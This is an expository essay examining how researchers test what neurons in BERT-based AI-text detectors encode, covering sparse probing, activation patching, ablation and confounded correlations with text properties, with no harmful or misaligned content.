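# What the neurons in an AI-text detector encode: from causal tests to a tested description

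## Detectors, neurons and three meanings of "encode"

An AI-text detector is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Some detectors apply a formula to the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to the words. Others are neural networks that learned the difference from labelled examples. Researchers have begun to look inside these networks for the internal numbers, or neurons, that drive the verdict. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, selected between 45 and 62 neurons from a pool of 9,216 for each of six language models. A classifier that used only the selected neurons still judged 86.5 to 97.2% of texts correctly, depending on the language model. It is harder to find out what the neurons respond to in the text, which could be long words, tidy paragraphs or something with no everyday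 name. People tend to say that a neuron "encodes" a property, which can mean at least three different things.

The answer matters most to the people whose writing a detector flags. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, list peer review, education, admissions, journalism and content moderation as places where detectors now feed into decisions about individuals, usually in a form that nobody can inspect or contest. A wrongly flagged reviewer may lose reputation, which is why Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, concentrate on error rates of 1% and below for human texts. Some people are still wrongly accused at those rates, and they can't answer a score of 0.97. They could check, dispute or explain a reason such as "The text has unusually long words", provided it accurately describes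 what produced the score.

### From text to verdict

BERT, the language model that Blicharz and Grunwald studied, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps at most 512 of them. It also adds an extra token at the start that doesn't represent any word. Each token gets a list of 768 numbers, which twelve layers revise in turn. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer.

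A layer does two things. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" nearby. A feed-forward network then works on each token's list separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what was already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

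*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this running total, the "residual stream", as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and writes to. The extra token at the front can gather information from the whole text in this way, so its hidden state, the CLS vector, serves as a summary.

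The last stage is a small classifier. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number in the summary by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The result, called the logit, means "AI" if it is above zero and "human" if it is below. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability. Zero is only the default cut-off. To compare detectors fairly in *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) set each detector's cut-off so that it mislabelled 5% of human texts.

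There are two common ways to build such a detector, and they differ in whether training changes the neurons. The first is to fine-tune a language model. For their auditable detector, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues took gemma-2-2b, Google's open language model, replaced the part that predicts the next word with a classifier, and trained the model on labelled texts. This kind of training changes the hidden states, so a neuron may take its present form because that form helps detection. The second is to freeze the language model and train only a probe, a simple classifier that reads its hidden states. Blicharz and Grunwald did this with BERT. They joined the CLS vectors from all twelve layers (12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers) and fitted a logistic regression to them, which reached 90.5 to 98.8% accuracy. BERT's own weights stayed fixed, so its neurons did not adapt to detection, and only the probe's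 weights connect them to that task. A neuron in a frozen model is thus more likely to track some general property of language that happens to be useful for detection than to track machine authorship as such.

Three collections of text recur in this work:

- **RAID** starts from 14,971 human documents in eight kinds of writing, from news to recipes, and adds the output of 11 generators under four settings for choosing the next word. Versions altered by 11 kinds of attack, such as paraphrase or misspelling, bring the total above six million.
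- **The COLING 2025 data** come from a competition that Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, describe. The English part merges three older datasets into 610,767 training and 261,758 development texts, and two further test sets draw on other sources, including student essays and peer reviews.
- **The Peer Review Detection Benchmark (PRDB)**, by Yu and colleagues, contains 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Half are human. The other half come from five generators, whose prompts included the reviewer guidelines and a decision to match the human review.

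### Two things called a neuron

Blicharz and Grunwald use "neuron" to mean any one of the 768 coordinates of a hidden state, following the older custom in language research. Other researchers use the word only for a unit inside the feed-forward network, and BERT has 3,072 of those per layer. Borile and Abrate, whose work on a fine-tuned BERT detector Blicharz and Grunwald discuss, mean the feed-forward units. Two papers can therefore both report on "neurons in a BERT detector" without describing any of the same units. This split roughly matches the one Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?* between two research communities that studied similar questions about language models but used separate vocabularies.

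A feed-forward unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes the result through a nonlinear function, for instance one that turns every negative value into zero. The function acts on each unit separately, which makes each unit a distinct part of the computation. A hidden-state coordinate is not distinct in this way. If we replace the first two coordinates of every hidden state with their sum and their difference (each divided by √2) and adjust the surrounding weights to match, every output of the idealised network that Barez and colleagues describe stays exactly the same, but "neuron 1" is now a blend of the old neurons 1 and 2. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over the other.

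Real networks don't fit this picture exactly. BERT's rescaling steps act on each coordinate separately, and Blicharz and Grunwald cite earlier findings that single coordinates in BERT carry meaningful signal. Still, we need more evidence to treat a hidden-state neuron as a natural thing to describe than we do for a feed-forward unit.

Both sorts can also be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Barez and colleagues use the term fairly strictly, requiring that the neuron take large values for two distinct concepts and that changing it affect the network's behaviour for both. One proposed cause is superposition. A network that represents more properties than it has coordinates could store each property as a direction, a fixed pattern across many coordinates, with the directions overlapping.

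An example with two neurons and three properties shows how this works. Suppose long words change the activations of neurons A and B by (0.87, 0.5), bulleted lists by (−0.87, 0.5), and quoted speech by (0, −1). Neuron B rises equally for long words and lists, so a researcher who looked only at B would find it confusing. But a later layer can still pick out long words by applying a simple cut-off to 0.87 × A + 0.5 × B, which is about 1 when only long words are present and about −0.5 when only one of the other two properties is. The scheme works as long as few properties are present at once.

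This is why researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the directions instead of studying the neurons. But superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appeared even though the network had enough coordinates to give every property its own.

### Carrying, using, representing

Suppose the machine texts in a dataset tend to have longer words than the human texts, and the activation of one neuron in a detector rises with word length. This example is invented but plausible. Blicharz and Grunwald compared their most heavily weighted neurons with four simple text statistics, and average word length gave the strongest match for five of the six generators, although the matching neuron's activation rose with word length in some cases and fell in others. Does the invented neuron encode word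 length?

The neuron certainly **carries information** about word length. In the technical sense, information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H measures uncertainty in bits. If half the texts have long words, and the neuron is high in 80% of these and 20% of the rest, then reading the neuron removes 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about word length. If the dataset also has equal numbers of machine and human texts, and long words occur in 80% of the machine texts and 20% of the human ones, the neuron carries about 0.10 bits about authorship, even though it responds only to word length. If formal vocabulary occurs in 90% of the texts with long words and 10% of the others, the neuron carries 0.17 bits about formality.

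A probe trained on this neuron would beat chance on all three properties, so carrying information about a property is an easy standard to meet. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the kinds of ink available at the factory where it was printed, though nobody would call it a map of ink.

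The detector may also **use** the neuron to reach its verdict. A neuron could track word length perfectly and still go unused, if the classifier gave it a weight of zero. Researchers test for use by changing the neuron's value and observing the output. They either copy in the value from another text (activation patching) or fix it at its average (mean ablation). If the verdict changes, the neuron affects it, but not necessarily because of word length. Replacing the value changes all the information it carries at once, including word length, formality and authorship.

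Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, accounts for this difficulty in the definition of use. A network uses its information about a property only if the output gets worse after an intervention that meets two conditions. The intervention must reduce the information about that property, as measured by every successful probe that plausibly stands in for the way later layers read it. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. One of Harding's examples shows why the second condition is needed. When BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose an experimenter erases what the hidden state carries about singular and plural, and BERT loses this preference. If the same edit also scrambled what the hidden state carried about the sentence's grammar,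 the experiment doesn't show that BERT was using the information about singular and plural in particular.

The strongest claim is that the neuron **represents** word length, rather than something that merely correlates with it. Harding proposes three criteria for representation: the internal state bears information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could in principle get the property wrong. The last criterion, misrepresentation, separates a state that is about something from one that only varies with it. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because some internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing only that state so that it indicates a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more acceptable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational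 Explanation* applies the same criteria to a small network that judges whether pairs of items match. It describes a case where it is natural to say that the network misrepresents two different inputs as the same, which helps explain its wrong answer.

 In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) the items might be faces, and the property "showing the same expression".

The criterion distinguishes between describing the detector's neuron as representing word length and describing it as representing machine authorship. Suppose a human writes an essay with long words, the neuron's activation is high, and the detector wrongly answers "AI". If the neuron represents word length, it is correct about this essay, and the error comes from the classifier's reliance on word length. If it represents machine authorship, the neuron itself is wrong. An engineer who accepted the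 word-length description would add human texts with long words to the training data, while one who accepted the authorship description would look for what caused the neuron's incorrect activation.

Yetman leaves the possibility of error out of the definition and offers four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The ink is excluded because nobody's navigation depends on it. Yetman also warns, following the philosopher William Ramsey, that machine-learning researchers call almost any causal step between input and output a "representation", which deprives the word of meaning. For the invented neuron, the two accounts require much the same evidence. It must connect the detector's behaviour to word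 length specifically, beyond showing that the neuron affects the verdict.

That evidence may not exist within a single dataset. Lowering the neuron's activation on the human essay improves the verdict, but the activation is a single number, so lowering it changes whatever it indicates about length, formality and authorship together. Harding accepts that when properties are correlated in the training data, it can be indeterminate which of them a state represents. If every text with long words in the dataset is also formal, we can't use those texts to decide between the two descriptions. We would need texts that have one property without the other, such as a formal letter in short words or a chatty post full of long place names.

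## What the causal tests establish

Use is the easiest of the three meanings of "encode" to test, because a researcher can change a neuron's value and observe the verdict. Blicharz and Grunwald did this for detectors of six generators: GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT-30B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-Chat and Cohere-Command. They call a few dozen neurons sufficient because copying those neurons' values from a machine text into a human one can turn the verdict to "AI". Yet erasing what the same neurons carry barely reduces the detector's accuracy. Although these results seem contradictory, both follow from the way the detector adds up its score, which is also why we can't learn from either of them what the neurons respond to.

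### Choosing the neurons

For each generator, Blicharz and Grunwald drew 7,500 texts from RAID, half written by humans and half by machines, across six kinds of writing. They ran each text through frozen BERT once, stored the resulting 9,216 numbers, and rescaled each number to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training texts.

Then they split the texts into five parts, trained on four, and tested on the fifth, rotating until each part had served as the test set. They did this for three random shuffles of the data, which gave 15 runs, and trained two separate probes in each run.

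The first probe selects neurons. It is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which means that training minimises

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₉₂₁₆|),

where wᵢ is the weight on neuron i and λ sets how strict the penalty is. A neuron that improves the predictions too little to pay for its weight ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Between 53 and 92 neurons kept a non-zero weight in any one run. Those that did so in at least 12 of the 15 runs make up the stable set of 45 to 62 neurons.

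The experimenters use the second probe to judge the effect of altering its input, and they keep the probe itself fixed throughout. It takes all 9,216 numbers as input. Its training penalizes the squares of the weights (an L2 penalty), which shrinks the weights but rarely sets any to zero.

The general approach, sparse probing, comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes limited to k neurons to detect more than 100 text properties, such as being in French or being Python code, in seven Pythia language models. They worked with feed-forward units and saw no reason to expect properties to line up with single coordinates of the hidden state. The short list that Blicharz and Grunwald found may therefore show only that a strict penalty can find a short list that works. Gurnee and colleagues also warned that probing alone gives limited insight into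 causes.

### The four tests

In forward patching, the experimenters pair a human text from the test part with a random machine text of the same kind, such as a news article with another news article. They copy the machine text's values for the selected neurons into the human text's list and leave the other 9,000 or so values unchanged. If the judge's verdict changes from "human" to "AI", the text has flipped. Reverse patching copies values from human texts into machine texts. Mean ablation sets the selected neurons to their averages over the training data. In the last test, the experimenters train a new probe that reads only the stable neurons.

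| Generator | Accuracy of the full probe | Human texts flipped to "AI" (random neurons) | Machine texts flipped to "human" (random neurons) | Points of accuracy lost by ablation | Accuracy of a new probe on the stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 1.23% (0.08%) | 0.65% (0.07%) | 0.03 | 97.2% |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 3.13% (0.32%) | 2.41% (0.33%) | 0.11 | 91.3% |
| MPT | 97.2% | 1.52% (0.14%) | 1.36% (0.17%) | 0.05 | 94.4% |
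| Mistral | 97.1% | 1.73% (0.12%) | 1.35% (0.14%) | 0.10 | 93.4% |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 1.07% (0.11%) | 0.92% (0.08%) | 0.11 | 96.0% |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 8.15% (0.79%) | 5.74% (0.77%) | 1.06 | 86.5% |

The flip rates are low. A test part has 750 human texts, so the GPT-4 figure is about nine texts. Blicharz and Grunwald therefore rely mainly on the comparison with random sets of the same size, which flipped 10 to 16 times fewer human texts and 7 to 12 times fewer machine texts.

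That comparison shows that not just any 70 neurons would do. But these neurons were selected using the first probe because they help to tell machine texts from human ones, so we would expect them to do better than random neurons. The experiment also shows that their advantage holds for new texts and for a second probe with different weights.

Some flips may also be unrelated to authorship. If a human text sits close to the cut-off, values from another human text might push it over. Repeating the experiment with human donors would have measured this. That check matters most for Cohere, because the full probe separates its texts least well. The random sets don't control for this effect, because random neurons have less influence on the score.

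### What a patch does to the score

The judge is linear, so we can write down exactly what happens. Call the rescaled value of neuron i in a text zᵢ. The logit is a constant plus the sum of wᵢzᵢ over all 9,216 neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald edit the stored list and do not run BERT again, so every unselected neuron keeps its old value and its term in the sum stays the same. That leaves

change in logit = sum over the selected neurons of wᵢ × (donor's value − target's value).

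The probe's weights and the two lists of numbers fully determine the result, so anyone who has them can work it out without running an experiment.

Blicharz and Grunwald describe one case in full. The target is a human news article that the probe gives a 0.007 probability of being machine-written. The donor is a Cohere news article of about the same length, and this time the patch covers the 62 stable neurons. The patch raises the probability to 0.654. The logit for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the score rose from −4.95 to 0.64, a shift of about 5.6. That is an average of 0.09 per neuron, although some neurons will have contributed much more and others may have lowered the score.

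They call the case representative because the same draw of donors flipped 47 of the 750 human texts, close to the usual rate for Cohere. But the article itself is not typical, since it is among the 6% that flipped. Whether a text flips also depends heavily on its starting probability. The same shift of 5.6 would move an article with a probability of 0.001 from a logit of −6.9 to −1.3, or a probability of 0.21, which would not count as a flip.

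Counting flips has a known weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against yes-or-no measures in exploratory work, because these make a component look decisive if it happens to move the output the last bit past a threshold, and unimportant if it contributes substantially without crossing it. They prefer differences in logits. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that the choice of measure can change which parts of a model appear to matter. For a linear probe, the average shift in the logit would be easy to report and wouldn't depend on how close each text was to the cut-off.

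A hypothetical example shows how the four results fit together. Suppose a human text has a logit of −6, with −1.5 from the selected neurons and −4.5 from all the others. In a machine-written donor text, the same selected neurons contribute +1.5.

- After patching, the logit is −4.5 + 1.5 = −3, and the verdict is still "human".
- After mean ablation, the selected neurons contribute nothing, because their rescaled average is zero. The logit is −4.5, still "human".
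- With only the selected neurons left in the sum, the logit is −1.5, which is again "human" and correct.

So neurons can classify a text correctly by themselves and still have little effect on the verdict when thousands of others favor the same verdict. If the other neurons had contributed only −1, the patch would have flipped the verdict (−1 + 1.5 = 0.5), while ablation would have left the total at −1. On average, ablation should move a text about half as far as a donor from the other group does, because the training data contain equal numbers of human and machine texts and the overall average therefore lies halfway between the two groups' averages. Accuracy can also hide the effects of ablation, because a text that becomes wrong can cancel one that becomes right.

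The two directions of patching are also not fully independent, because swapping a machine text and a human text as donor and target changes the sign of the shift but not its size. The lower flip rates when machine texts are the targets therefore come from the unpatched neurons, as Blicharz and Grunwald also suggest, and don't mean that the patched neurons are better at producing AI verdicts than at maintaining them. The unpatched neurons evidently leave fewer machine texts than human texts close enough to the cut-off for the shift to flip the verdict.

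### Sufficient and necessary

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. They score necessity as the share of performance lost when researchers replace the component's activations with reference values, and sufficiency as the share that remains when researchers replace all other activations instead.

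The selected neurons are hardly necessary by the first score. Even for Cohere, ablating them removes only 1.06 of the 90.5 points of accuracy, or about 1%. They may still be relevant, since Barez and colleagues note that strict necessity is generally hard to achieve because many behaviours of neural networks run through several redundant pathways.

A flip rate of 1 or 8% doesn't really measure sufficiency in the second sense, since all the other neurons stay active. Blicharz and Grunwald came much closer in another experiment, where they fixed every neuron outside the stable set at its average and applied the original judge to the result. Their figures imply an accuracy between about 82% for Cohere and 97% for GPT-4, which is 91 to 98% of the judge's accuracy with all neurons intact. Guessing would give a bit over 50% on this relative scale, as half the texts are human. This is good evidence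 that the stable neurons contain most of the information a linear classifier needs.

The new probe trained on these neurons supports the same conclusion, but it is less clear how much of its accuracy depends on selecting these particular neurons. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such results with random sets of the same size. Blicharz and Grunwald do this for patching and ablation but not for the retrained probe, and a probe trained on 60 random BERT coordinates might also do quite well. Each test text had also helped to choose the stable set in other runs, so the accuracies may be slightly too high, though the effect is probably small with thousands of texts and about 60 neurons.

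More generally, a probe's accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well its neurons were selected, because a good probe can be accurate even with poorly chosen neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) demonstrated this on a multilingual version of BERT in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They used three methods to rank neurons by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender, then gave two kinds of probe the top neurons from each ranking, as well as from random and reversed rankings. In about half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with random or lowest-ranked neurons than the other did with the neurons it had itself ranked highest, at least once the probes had enough neurons.

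### Patching inside a running network

Activation patching usually means rerunning the model with an activation replaced, which is more demanding than editing a stored list. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard procedure using a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, then run it on the second to see the normal answer. They then run the second prompt again, replace one activation with the saved one, and let all later layers compute from there. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the context of the second prompt.

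In BERT, the running total would carry a change to one coordinate at layer 5 into the later layers, which could also respond to it, so a real patch would alter thousands of the 9,216 numbers. Blicharz and Grunwald instead combined a donor's value at layer 5 with the target's unchanged values at layer 6, a combination that BERT might never produce from any text.

Their results don't show whether a real patch would have a larger or smaller effect. The effect could grow as later layers build on it, or shrink because networks sometimes compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until another component fails and then take over part of its function. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

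The parts of a running network can also interact, so that their effects don't simply add. Suppose a component C responds only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run then doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough for C, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to show that patching in the two directions tests different things. In the linear probe, each neuron adds its own term to the logit regardless of the others, so the two directions give nearly the same information.

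Even a successful patch in a running network doesn't show how the network computed the patched value. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching only the neuron restores the right answer, because its saved value already includes the information the head copied. A researcher who stopped there would know that the neuron was sufficient but would miss the head. Similarly, BERT computed the values that Blicharz and Grunwald copy, in up to twelve layers, before their experiment began, so the experiment doesn't show how BERT arrived at them.

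Antverg and Belinkov edited hidden states at one layer, passed them through the remaining layers, and observed which words the model predicted. They could usually set about 400 of the 768 coordinates at layer 2 to zero without affecting the output. Shifting coordinates from the average for one grammatical value towards the average for another was far more effective. Shifting 50 coordinates chosen for Spanish gender at layer 2 changed 49% of the predicted words, and 37% of all predictions became the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 to zero changed only 1%. The shifts were up to eight times the difference between the averages, so the results show more about what the later layers can respond to than about what happens in ordinary text. But they show that neurons can matter to a network even when setting them to zero has little effect.

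The effect of deleting a neuron's value also depends on what replaces it. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that normally guesses 73% of hidden words correctly. It still guessed 51% correctly when the replacements were averages, but only 16 to 25% when they came from randomised or unrelated inputs. Some of that damage comes from unusual values disrupting the later layers, not from the loss of information. Blicharz and Grunwald raise a similar concern about their own mean ablation and treat the result as a lower bound. I think the concern has little force here because the neurons feed a weighted sum with no later layers to disrupt, so setting a neuron to its average just removes its term.

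"Causally sufficient" therefore has a narrow meaning in this study. A linear classifier can tell most machine texts from human ones using only the selected neurons' values, and putting those values into another text's list moves the score by a predictable amount. Because that classifier is the detector's last step, this is a causal fact about the detector. It does not show how BERT computes the values. It also does not show what they mean, because the formula contains only weights and differences between values. A neuron that tracks word length and a neuron that tracks bulleted lists would pass the test equally well if their weights and values were the same.

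Choosing donors more carefully would narrow this down. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. For a prompt about the Colosseum, a donor prompt about the Louvre locates information about the landmark, while the same sentence in Italian locates information about the language. In the RAID experiment, each donor is the same kind of writing as its target but can differ in topic, length, vocabulary, layout and everything else. A closer match was possible, because each machine text in RAID has a human counterpart from the same source.

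### Other neurons would have served as well

The detector uses all 9,216 neurons, and the stable set depends partly on the selection method, so the neurons in that set are not the only ones a description has to explain.

Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on it. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets a tenth, so it favors neither. In practice the copies are never perfect, and small chance differences in the training texts determine which ones the first probe selects. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 if one neuron gets all the weight, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if all ten share it, so the judge spreads its weight evenly. If we then patch the one neuron that the first probe selected, only a tenth of the signal changes, because the judge gives that neuron a weight of 0.1. This is probably a large part of why so few texts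 flip and why ablation does so little damage. Gurnee and colleagues list this problem among the weaknesses of sparse probing, since the search for the smallest set of neurons can miss important ones that duplicate others.

Blicharz and Grunwald emphasise how consistently the method picks the same neurons. They measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Between runs it averages 0.67 to 0.76, against about 0.004 for random sets. But any two runs share roughly three quarters or more of their training texts. In a preliminary trial, Blicharz and Grunwald drew samples of 1,000 texts from a pool of about 10,000, so two samples hardly overlapped. At a setting that selected around 50 neurons, the index was between 0.21 and 0.38. Smaller samples are noisier, which explains some of the drop, but the choice of neurons clearly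 depends on the texts as well as on BERT.

The number of neurons selected also depends on the settings. With 7,500 texts and GPT-4 as the generator, the same trial selected 18 neurons under the strictest penalty and 283 under the loosest. For Cohere, the range was 13 to 642. Blicharz and Grunwald considered only penalties that kept at least 50 neurons and chose the one that gave the most consistent selection. That is reasonable, but the "under 1% of neurons" figure reflects their choice of penalty as much as the detector itself.

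They also tried ranking each neuron alone by its AUC, the probability that a random machine text has a higher value on the neuron than a random human text. An AUC of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't help at all, and an AUC near 0 or 1 means it separates the two groups almost perfectly. They kept neurons above 0.7 or below 0.3. The overlap with the L1 selection was low (Jaccard index between 0.05 and 0.19), so they conclude that the two methods pick largely different neurons.

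For four of the six generators, the index is low mostly because the two lists differ so much in length. For GPT-4, the AUC method kept 491 neurons on average and the L1 probe kept 74. Even if all 74 were among the 491, the index would be only 0.15. The reported 0.13 implies that about 64 of them were. So the L1 probe mostly chose neurons that are good on their own, and left out more than 400 others that also passed the AUC test. It might have chosen any of those if the sample or the penalty had been a little different.

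In GPT-2, by contrast, the two lists have almost the same length, 85 and 86, but share only about 15 neurons. So about 70 of the neurons that the L1 probe selected are fairly weak at distinguishing human from machine text individually, and must be useful in combination with others. One way a neuron can help is by cancelling noise. Suppose neuron A's activation rises with both machine authorship and scientific topics, while neuron B's rises only with scientific topics. Then A − B is a cleaner sign of authorship than A alone, and a probe will give B a negative weight even though B is equally high in human and machine texts. It would therefore be a mistake to describe B as a marker of machine writing just because the probe selected it.

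## Comparing neurons with measurable properties of the text

To investigate what a neuron responds to, which the probe's weights don't show, we can compare its activation with any property of the text that a program can measure. Blicharz and Grunwald compared activations with mean word length, mean sentence length, punctuation density and type-token ratio. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so repetitive texts score low.

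For each generator, they took the ten stable neurons with the largest weights in the first probe and correlated each neuron with each property across 9,996 texts. They measured the properties only on the tokens that BERT had processed, which excludes anything past the 512-token limit. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings. It is 1 if texts with longer words always have higher activations, −1 if they always have lower ones, and near 0 if there is no overall trend. Its square is roughly the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for.

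| Generator | Property with the strongest correlation | ρ | Share of variance | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Word length | +0.41 | 16% | Layer 12, no. 308 |
| GPT-2 | Word length | +0.54 | 29% | Layer 1, no. 661 |
| MPT | Type-token ratio | −0.48 | 23% | Layer 1, no. 188 |
| Mistral | Word length | −0.51 | 26% | Layer 5, no. 531 |
| LLaMA | Word length | +0.44 | 20% | Layer 12, no. 308 |
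| Cohere | Word length | −0.45 | 21% | Layer 5, no. 531 |

Of the 40 correlations per generator, 31 to 37 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. With so many texts, even a correlation of about 0.02, which accounts for 0.04% of the variance, would pass. The ten neurons are also only a small part of what the detector uses. In the patching experiment, copying only the ten highest-weighted neurons flipped 0.15 to 0.99% of human texts, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the flips from the whole selected set.

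Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected neurons partly track surface properties of the text but don't reduce to any single one. They may well be right, but the correlations mix human and machine texts, so they can't establish even that the neurons partly track these properties.

### What the label produces by itself

If machine texts have longer words than human ones, any neuron that separates the two groups will correlate with word length across the whole collection. This can happen even if the neuron's activation doesn't correlate with word length within either group.

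Let X be the activation and Y the property, and suppose half the texts are machine-written. Let d_X be the average of X in the machine texts minus its average in the human texts, and define d_Y in the same way. The covariance of X and Y across all texts then splits into two parts:

cov(X, Y) = average covariance within the two groups + d_X × d_Y / 4.

If X and Y are unrelated within each group, the first part is zero. Dividing the rest by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of d_X × d_Y / (4 × s_X × s_Y). The label itself, coded as 1 for machine and 0 for human, has a difference of 1 between the groups and a standard deviation of ½, so the correlation of X with the label is d_X / (2 × s_X), and similarly for Y. Multiplying these two correlations gives exactly the expression we had before:

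r(X, Y) = r(X, label) × r(Y, label).

A neuron that correlates 0.6 with the label and a property that correlates 0.7 with it will therefore correlate 0.42 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. That is slightly higher than the GPT-4 result. The rule also holds for Spearman's ρ, because it is an ordinary correlation between ranks.

Correlations of 0.6 and 0.7 with the label are high, though. With groups of equal size, the rank correlation with the label is √3 × (AUC − 0.5), so it can't exceed 0.87, and 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to AUCs of about 0.85 and 0.90. GPT-2's correlation of 0.54 is especially hard to explain by the label alone. Most of the neurons selected for GPT-2 have AUCs between 0.3 and 0.7, which limits their correlation with the label to 0.35. Even if word length separated the two groups perfectly, the product of the two correlations with the label would be only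 0.30. So unless neuron 661 has an AUC outside that range, something besides the label must connect it to word length.

In some datasets, simple properties do separate the groups that well. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a logistic regression on 27 surface properties, including word length and type-token ratio but not the words themselves. It scored between 0.833 and 0.997 on ten collections of scientific texts, where 1 is perfect. They note that such a result is evidence about the data and doesn't show that any detector uses these properties. Blicharz and Grunwald don't report how strongly word length or the individual neurons correlate with the label in RAID, so we can't subtract the label's contribution from their figures.

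If we knew those correlations, we could estimate what remains within the groups:

r within groups = (r(X, Y) − r(X, label) × r(Y, label)) / √((1 − r(X, label)²) × (1 − r(Y, label)²)).

If neuron 308 and word length each correlated 0.5 with the GPT-4 label, their reported correlation of 0.41 would shrink to about 0.21 within the groups, or 4% of the variance instead of 16%. Differences between the groups can also mask or reverse a real relationship. For example, if the label correlates −0.6 with a neuron and +0.7 with word length, and the neuron and word length correlate +0.5 within the groups, their overall correlation is −0.13.

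In an extreme case, Enkhbayar (2025, *Atomic Literary Styling*) looked for neurons that separate Herman Melville's prose from AI-generated text. The strongest neuron's averages for the two groups were 3.12 standard deviations apart, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.84 with authorship if the groups are the same size. Any property that correlates 0.6 with authorship would then be expected to correlate about 0.5 with this neuron. Enkhbayar inspected the passages with the highest activations and concluded that the neuron responds to short words such as "said", "made", "took" and "put". But these are also all common verbs, and half the words in Enkhbayar's example passage have two or more syllables ("awhile", "perfect", "silence", "rallying", "faculties"). Melville's prose differs from a language model's in so many ways that comparing the two can't show that the neuron responds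 to word length in particular.

### Comparing like with like

Genre causes the same problem as the label. Scientific abstracts tend to have longer words than Reddit posts, so a neuron that distinguishes academic from casual writing will correlate with word length for that reason alone. The simplest fix for both problems is to compute the correlation separately within each combination of genre and label, such as human abstracts or machine Reddit posts. If the 9,996 texts divide evenly among the twelve groups, each has 833, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.07. A neuron that responds to word length should show a similar correlation in most of the groups. Blicharz and Grunwald do not report these within-group correlations, although they already have the data to compute them.

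They could also compare each machine text with its human counterpart in RAID. For each pair, they would subtract the human text's activation from the machine text's, do the same for word length, and correlate the two differences. The subtraction removes any effect of topic and genre that is equal in both texts. If machine authorship itself raises the activation by a fixed amount, it adds the same constant to every difference and doesn't affect the correlation. The correlation would therefore test whether the activation rises most in the pairs where the generator lengthened the words most. It would still include the effects of other properties that change along with word length, such as formality.

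Another way to remove the label is to study only one group. *Style as a Confound* (2026) relates linguistic properties of academic writing by non-native English speakers to the responses of 13 detectors. Since all the texts are human, differences between human and machine authorship can't produce the correlations. But the study included no machine texts with comparable editing, so it can't show whether the detectors respond to the same properties in such texts. It recommends adding matched human and machine texts.

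### Four properties together

Blicharz and Grunwald write that all four properties combined leave most of the variance in these neurons unexplained. But they don't report a regression on all four, and the largest single correlation doesn't determine how much the four explain together. If the properties are uncorrelated, their shares of the variance add up, so four properties that each explain 16%, the figure for GPT-4, would together explain 64%.

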